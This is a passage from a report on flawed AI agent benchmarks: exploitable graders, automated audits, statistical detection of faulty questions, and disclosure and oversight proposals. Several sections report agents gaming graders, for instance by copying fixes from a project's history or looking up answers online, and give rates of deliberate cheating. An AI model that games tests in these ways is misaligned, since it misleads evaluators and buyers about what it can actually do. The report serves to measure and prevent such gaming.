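One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched for new ones, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. If an agent and its grader run in the same environment, a patch can block one way of interfering with grading but can't separate the two. The benchmark's builders have to do that, as Terminal-Bench's did when they moved grading to a separate container.

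Wang, Li and colleagues ran three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro, the four benchmarks that had responded well. They report that the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. They chose these four for their sounder designs, so a typical benchmark would probably do worse.

A grader that rejects every submission can't be exploited, so a repaired grader must also accept legitimate solutions. Zhong, Segal and colleagues built a similar loop with a third agent, a solver, that attempts each task honestly after every patch. If the solver fails, the loop discards the patch.

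Their KernelBench experiment shows why the solver matters. To save money, they replaced the solver with a single reference solution. Successful attacks fell to zero, but the final grader also rejected every honest solution from two stronger models. The patches had blocked the standard way of submitting code, which the reference solution didn't use. After the team loosened two of the defences, honest pass rates returned to 98% and 92%, and the attacks still failed.

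In a test with a real solver on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, repairing the graders reduced a stronger model's success at cheating from 39% to 17%, but its success with already published tricks fell only from 50% to 39%. The repairs also lowered the pass rate of honest attempts from 76% to 65%, a loss of about one in seven of the model's honest passes.

Some tasks could not be fixed. One required securely overwriting a file, but from inside the container an overwritten file looks the same as a deleted one.

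A grader can still be vulnerable after an attacking agent stops finding new exploits. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, the agent couldn't see the grader's code and found nothing more after two rounds, yet 52% of attacks based on published tricks still worked.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a later loop that separates the grader from the agent before the attacks begin. According to Rajan, the loop cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

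Rajan also tested whether models write good repairs for coding benchmarks. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% rejected the correct solution. In a run that didn't check for this problem, a judging model marked seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan later accepted a new test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong one failed. This rule produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's training data.

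### Using models to find honest mistakes

BenchGuard uses a model to read a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment together and find contradictions among them, without an agent having to attempt the task. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped check. They found 12 defects, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. One task asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but its grader checked for the drugs' names.

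That result doesn't show how many defects BenchGuard missed. A better test is BIXBench, a biology benchmark in which experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, correcting 24 separate issues. The best single model found 13 of the 24 (54.2%), and five models together found 20 (83.3%), at a total cost of under $15.

The five models also produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor. On the revised tasks, 38.7% of the best single model's findings matched an issue the experts had corrected. The true precision may be higher, because the experts missed issues too. For example, all five models noticed that one reference solution silently dropped two samples, which the experts hadn't flagged. But when Tu and colleagues reviewed the findings that matched no revision, they found strong candidates for missed issues in only five tasks.

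Auto Benchmark Audit, the agent that Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used to inspect SWE-bench Verified, can open files and investigate in several steps. Using the same underlying model as BenchGuard, it found 62.5% of the BIXBench issues, and 50.0% of its findings matched one of those issues. It also found 14 of 21 issues that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had fixed independently.

The audit flagged major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks across 168 benchmarks. People fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 such findings. If that rate held everywhere, about 19% of tasks would have a confirmed major issue, but this is a rough correction because the sample came from only 12 well-known benchmarks.

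### Searching for faulty questions with statistics

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for faulty questions in the pattern of models' results. If a benchmark measures one ability, the chance that model i answers question j correctly can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. Stronger models then have a better chance on every question, so success on one question should go with success on the others. Suppose 30 of the 40 weakest models get a question right but only 10 of the 40 strongest do. The answer key may be wrong, or the grader may reject the form in which the stronger models write their answers.

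The method ranks questions by how poorly they fit the pattern and sends the worst-fitting ones to human experts. On one arithmetic question, the grader had accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

The researchers tried this on nine question-and-answer benchmarks, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method performed best, 84% of those questions were faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) gives 84% as the precision across all nine, which overstates the result. The method also misses faults. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it placed many of the 88 questions already known to be faulty near the top of its list, but the rate at which it found them dropped quickly further down.

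A judging model can do the first review of benchmark questions. On 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of those it flagged as faulty really were faulty. Most of these had grading problems, which are relatively easy for a model to recognise.

The method is harder to use on agent benchmarks. Truong and colleagues recommend results from 60 to 80 models from at least ten developers, and agent runs cost far more than answers to short questions. A sound task that tests an unusual skill may look faulty because scores on it don't track general ability. A security gap that no agent has used yet doesn't show up in the results.

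### Gaps that models actually use

An unearned score from BenchJack shows that a benchmark can be exploited, but it doesn't show that any model on the leaderboard cheated. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs for evidence that the agent had deliberately got around the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they confirmed this on at most 13% of the tasks each model had passed. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figure rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. The test conditions differed, so the changes may not be due to the models alone.

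Models exploited SWE-Bench Pro most often by copying the fix from the project's history. BenchJack's score there came mainly from other flaws, so a builder who repaired only those would have missed the gap that models were using. Still, the rise between the two Claude models is a good reason to close gaps that current models don't exploit.

Two people labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and the verdicts of Luo and colleagues' judging models matched theirs on all 31. The other eight were presumably the hard cases, so the models probably make some mistakes too.

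### Scores before and after a repair

Fixing a benchmark can raise or lower scores. Removing the tasks that Auto Benchmark Audit flagged raised average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%. Closing a shortcut usually lowers scores. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, three models had passed a robot-modelling task by finding the robot's description online. Without internet access, they passed only one of nine attempts.

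No fixed adjustment can convert old scores into new ones, because repairing a benchmark affects some models more than others. Removing the projects' later history from SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, lowered some models' scores by several points and did not change others. After an earlier correction of GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose in the ranking from third-lowest to second.

A repaired benchmark may soon need more repairs. Engineers spent 404 hours on the second version of SWE-Bench Pro, but Rajan still found that wrong patches passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on the statistical method, told Stanford HAI that benchmark makers mostly accept the need for better measurement but are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

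After a benchmark is repaired, someone has to rescore the older models before comparing them with newer ones. If only the grader has changed, a team that saved the agents' files can regrade them without running the agents again. If the instructions or the environment have changed, the agents must attempt the tasks again, and by then developers may have withdrawn some of the older models.

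## What disclosure for agent benchmarks would contain

A reader comparing a new model with an old one needs to know the conditions of both tests, but published results often omit them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model were about ten points apart. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the version labels on the official scaffold had changed in the meantime.

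### An audit of twelve papers

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA, test agents. The other four, such as MMLU, are older tests of knowledge, arithmetic or short programs. One auditor read each paper and its public code repository, and marked five fields as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1). A paper's score is the average of the fields that apply to it.

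| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The auditor gave credit only to papers that reported the tokens, dollars or running time their runs used, and none of the agent papers did. AgentBench came closest, with a rough count of calls to the model.

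None of the agent papers fully identified its environment either. Builders usually package an environment as a container image and refer to it by a *tag*, such as "latest", which they can later reassign to a different image. A *digest* is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, so it changes whenever they do. Some of the benchmarks came with tags, but none with a digest.

The auditor's marks weren't always consistent. SWE-bench lost half a point on model settings because its paper doesn't name the software that ran its open model, while AgentBench got full marks despite the same omission. MBPP, one of the older tests, got full marks for cost because its paper reports the computing used in training, but SWE-bench got no marks for cost even though its paper also reports training time.

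Removing the scaffold field, which doesn't apply to the older tests, would lower the agent benchmarks' average from 0.38 to 0.36. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest the opposite, that this field pulls the average down. The gap between the agent benchmarks and the older tests comes from the fields for cost, failure types, and benchmark version and subset.

A second auditor would probably change some marks but not close the gap, because raising one mark by half a point raises the agent average by only about 0.01. A bigger weakness is that the auditor had only the abstract and the code repository for OSWorld and MLE-bench, so those papers may report costs that the audit missed. The audit also covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, while a buyer is more likely to see a launch page or a leaderboard.

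*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, testing software and contributors. Of the model and benchmark combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. On agent benchmarks, every combination lacked the plan and limits of the evaluation. For 180 combinations reported by both a developer and an outside evaluator, the developers supplied none of the basic settings and the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% on average.

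These figures may overstate the problem, since a setting could appear in a paper's appendix and never reach the database. The database also shows that scores are rarely checked. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

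### One result, fully reported

The form below reports an invented result for "Model M" on "SheetFix", an imaginary benchmark of spreadsheet repairs. The last column gives the mistake a reader could make if that row's entry were missing.

| Entry | Specimen | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 62.0% (558 of 900 attempts) | Taking a share of attempts for a share of tasks |
| Benchmark and subset | SheetFix 2.1, all 300 public tasks | Comparing different versions, or taking part of the test for the whole |
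| Scaffold | Open-source scaffold, version 1.4, with its prompt and the environment's digest | Crediting the model with a gain that came from the scaffold |
| Tools and limits | Command line and file editor, no internet; 100 steps and 60 minutes per attempt | Taking a lack of time for a lack of ability |
| Model and date | Model M, high reasoning effort, on the developer's own service, 3–5 November 2026 | Assuming that a model sold later under the same name is the one in the test |
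| Tries | Three per task, all averaged | Taking the best of several tries for the success rate of one |
| Cost | $1.80 per attempt, $1,620 in total | Treating a cheap agent and an expensive one as equals |
| Grader | Database check 2.1.3; people regraded 100 passes and 100 fails, and found 8 false passes and 5 false fails | Taking every pass for finished work |
| Contamination | 55.0% on 100 private tasks that are newer than the model | Taking memory for skill |
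| Cheating | Reviewers read all 900 transcripts; 18 attempts passed by cheating and count as fails | Taking an exploit for an ability |
| Failures | 171 wrong results, 80 out of time or steps, 41 tool errors, 32 gave up, 18 cheated | Assuming that one repair would fix most failures |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 57.1% to 66.9% for similar tasks | Treating a small lead as a real one |
| Who ran it | The developer ran the test; an outside firm did the regrading | Taking a vendor's test for an independent one |

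The grader entry lets a reader correct the score. Let m be the measured score, u the share of passes that are false, and v the share of fails that are false. The true success rate is then

m(1 − u) + (1 − m)v

Here that is 0.62 × 0.92 + 0.38 × 0.05, or 58.9%. The calculation is simpler than the misgrading formula because the reviewers sampled this agent's own passes and fails. They regraded only 200 attempts, so the corrected score has a wider 95% interval, from about 53% to 65%. A buyer can also calculate that a completed attempt cost about $3.05, not $1.80.

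Other entries help a reader avoid overreacting. The score on the private tasks is seven points lower, which could be a sign of contamination, but the private tasks could also be harder, and with only 100 of them the standard error of the gap is about five points. Counting the cheating attempts as passes would raise the score only to 64.0%, so cheating affects this score less than the choice of tasks does.

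The date matters because a company can change the model behind a name without telling anyone. The provider that runs the model can matter too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities on different providers, for example because one has compressed it to save money.

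Evaluators often have a good reason to run only part of a benchmark, because a full run of SWE-bench or WebArena can cost thousands of dollars per model. This becomes a problem when readers mistake the subset for the full test. A few anecdotes about failures can't replace counts. AgentBench got full marks for its failure types because it reports how often runs ended because of an invalid action, an invalid format, or a length or step limit.

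### How the existing proposals compare

Moghadasi and Ghaderi publish a template with fields for cost, failures and most of the settings in the specimen. It has no field for measured grader error, contamination, cheating or uncertainty. They chose to record what happened in a run, not whether the result was sound, so a developer could complete the template for a score from a badly broken benchmark.

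Ganhotra starts from the benchmark instead, with the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would state:

- how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the builders did about leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any cleaner subset

This would have helped readers of SWE-bench Verified scores, some of which depended on guessing a function's name. But Ganhotra's list doesn't cover the scaffold, the cost or the number of tries, so a developer could supply a complete audit trail and still report the best of ten attempts without saying so.

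NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers how to run a benchmark and report its results. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until March 31, but doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. According to Princeton University's comment, NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual tasks, and qualify their claims. The draft lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

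The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a requirement for any serious safety evaluation. When they used a model to check τ-bench transcripts, the most common violations for every agent were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores didn't show. They also want evaluators to say whether people will supervise the agent, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an agent working alone.

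In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a group called The Box Commons points out that test results increasingly inform third-party certification, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting, and that some of the people who use them are not technical experts. A form with 13 entries won't help those readers unless someone also explains in plain words which conclusions the score supports. NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments it received, so outsiders can read only those that commenters posted themselves.

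NIST has other drafts under way. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers public documents about AI more broadly. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) announces a draft on testing how much AI helps people do a task, with comments open until February 22.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that the international network had completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The document advises outside evaluators in detail to keep complete logs of the model and of any judging model, and to record the exact version of the code and every setting they used. They should also record the settings they tried and dropped, because someone who tests 20 prompts and reports only the best one will probably overstate the result.

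To avoid this bias, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests tuning prompts on 70% to 80% of the tasks and reporting the score on the rest. On a 300-task benchmark, that leaves 60 to 90 tasks for the score. At a success rate of around 60%, the margin of error would be 10 to 12 points either way. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a small benchmark may need a different split.

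The network's document excludes agent tests and the interpretation of results, although many of its practices apply to agents. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), covers evaluations of all kinds. ISED asks evaluators to publish at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system tested, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. The principles are sound, but two evaluators could follow them and still publish results that nobody can compare.

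STREAM is a narrower template for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. Reuel and colleagues compare their own system with 15 earlier schemes and tools, including the confusingly similar *EvalCards* (2025). In their comparison, STREAM covers only part of what should accompany a result and doesn't define a format for records of individual runs.

Many disclosure forms have been proposed, but Reuel and colleagues argue that evaluators have rarely adopted those they must fill in by hand, partly because each form repeats work they have already done. Their system therefore fills in its cards from existing records and shows readers which fields are empty, without grading anyone.

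Moghadasi and Ghaderi reach a similar conclusion. The twelve papers scored zero only where they omitted information, and none contained a false disclosure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote a patch of about 30 lines for each of two open-source tools, which saves the settings to a file after every run. Software can record versions, limits, tokens and dates this way with almost no extra work, but someone has to find out how often the grader was wrong before that can be recorded.

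### What companies publish now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, most of which don't concern evaluation. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously disclosed, but the fall can't be attributed to growing secrecy alone, because the researchers had also changed many of the indicators, added companies, and gathered the information themselves for six companies that didn't submit a report.

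They found that companies usually published test results but said little about their methods, often too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. This is a serious gap because outsiders can only infer contamination from a model's behaviour, while the developer can search the training data.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so a company can disclose far more than most do. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher, possibly because their customers ask more questions.

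Launch pages also report scores on benchmarks that nobody outside the company can see. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published no results for rivals' models and did not describe the tasks or how it checked them. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, led its May 2026 announcement of Composer 2.5 with scores on its own CursorBench.

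Even the number of tasks would help a reader judge OpenAI's 4.6-point gain. If the benchmark has 200 tasks with one attempt each, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the gain is probably real.

The tasks in an internal benchmark are less likely to leak, and a company that tests two of its own models under identical conditions can learn something that a public leaderboard wouldn't show. Ganhotra asks companies to publish the same audit trail for these benchmarks that a public one should have, not to give them up. OpenAI could keep its tasks private and still report where they came from, how many there are and how often the grader errs.

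AI companies' commercial interests are a reason to insist on this disclosure. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that build and sell AI also play a key part in designing and promoting its evaluations. The same score can serve as marketing and as evidence about whether the technology needs regulation.

### What should stay private

Publishing every task would let outsiders look for faults, but it would also let developers train on the tasks. ISED recommends holding back a large share of them, because a developer can use even a partial release to generate similar training material. How much to hold back is still under debate. A private portion also helps evaluators detect contamination, since an unusually large gap between the public and private scores is a warning sign.

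Faults are harder to find in a private test set because hardly anyone can audit it, whereas several teams could audit SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. The builders of a private set should at least publish a sample of tasks and the results of their own audit.

A dataset that tests dangerous capabilities, such as those involving weapons or cyberattacks, could help an attacker even if no model trains on it. ISED suggests giving the public a general description, trusted bodies such as government institutes more detail, and the developer the full findings so it can fix the weaknesses. The public description can include how experts built and checked the dataset, and perhaps some harmless invented examples.

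Most of the specimen form would be safe to publish even for these tests. The number of tries, the grader's error rate and the margin of error would give an attacker almost no help. The scaffold, the prompts and the transcripts are riskier, because a scaffold that makes a model better at hacking may also help a criminal. Safety can justify leaving out those three entries, but not publishing the score without the rest of the form.

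Full reporting also costs money. In the SheetFix example, if regrading takes half an hour per attempt at $100 an hour, regrading 200 attempts costs $10,000, about six times as much as running the test. Reading all 900 transcripts for cheating would add to that, although a model could screen them first and people could check a sample of its results.

A small research group doesn't have the resources to do this for every result. The international network acknowledges that evaluators with limited resources will have to choose, but doesn't say which items should come first. It would be sensible to require the entries that software can record from everyone, and the expensive checks only for results that will support a large purchase or a safety decision. Builders could also measure and publish the grader's error once for each version of a benchmark. This is much better than no estimate, but a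 poor substitute for regrading each agent's attempts, because error rates differ between agents.

### Private tests and outside auditors

An outside auditor can check the parts of a benchmark that are kept private. If SheetFix were entirely private, an auditor could draw tasks at random, try to solve them from the instructions alone, regrade a sample of attempts and publish the error rates. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer have to rely only on the company selling the agent.

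In such an arrangement, the developer wants to protect its model and the evaluator wants to protect the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluation needs to protect both. This is hard with a closed model, because an evaluator who sends private tasks to the developer's servers may reveal the test to the developer.

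NIST's AITE programme tests models on unpublished data. It is due to expand in four phases, starting with a limited number of outside models and tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST has cautioned against reading too much into the early results because they will cover few datasets.

Auditors also need enough time and information to do the work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and to information. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. A developer could therefore claim to follow the code while giving evaluators a few days with a model that refuses most of their requests.

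Better access wouldn't solve the whole problem. Several leading companies have promised to let outside evaluators examine their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results are useful. METR has had access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Anthropic redacted key evidence and OpenAI had to approve what METR published.

An auditor's access produces evidence that outsiders can use only if the auditor chooses which tasks and transcripts to examine and has the right to publish an unfavourable result without the developer's approval. The auditor should also list what it couldn't check. ISED calls for evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, since an auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient.

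### Who could require disclosure, and of whom

Leaderboard operators could act first, because they decide which results to list. They could require a settings file with every submission, show which fields are blank and group results that used the same scaffold. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that none of this requires reaching an agreement with other leaderboards or running any models. But a developer that dislikes the rules can still publish its score on its own launch page.

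Conferences and journals could require benchmark builders to report audits and grader errors. Machine-learning conferences already use a checklist for reproducible research, and reviewers could reject a benchmark whose builders have never measured how often its grader is wrong. Reviewers have no such influence over a company's product announcement.

Large buyers, such as government agencies and big companies, could make a completed disclosure form a condition of a contract, including for any internal benchmark cited in the sales material. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US law on procurement, performance measurement and evidence-based policy already gives public bodies the authority to demand more rigorous evaluation. If they are right, agencies could begin without waiting for Congress. Small companies have less bargaining power, but they would benefit if vendors published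 the forms they had to prepare for the government.

Regulators can require disclosure from unwilling developers. The EU's code of practice already expects evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Office can also demand information. But customers don't see a full report that a developer gives a regulator in confidence, so a rule would have to specify which entries become public.

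Any requirement should cover how hard the evaluator looked for problems as well as what it found. If developers only have to report the number of cheating attempts, one that reads 20 transcripts and finds none will look better than one that reads 900 and finds 18.
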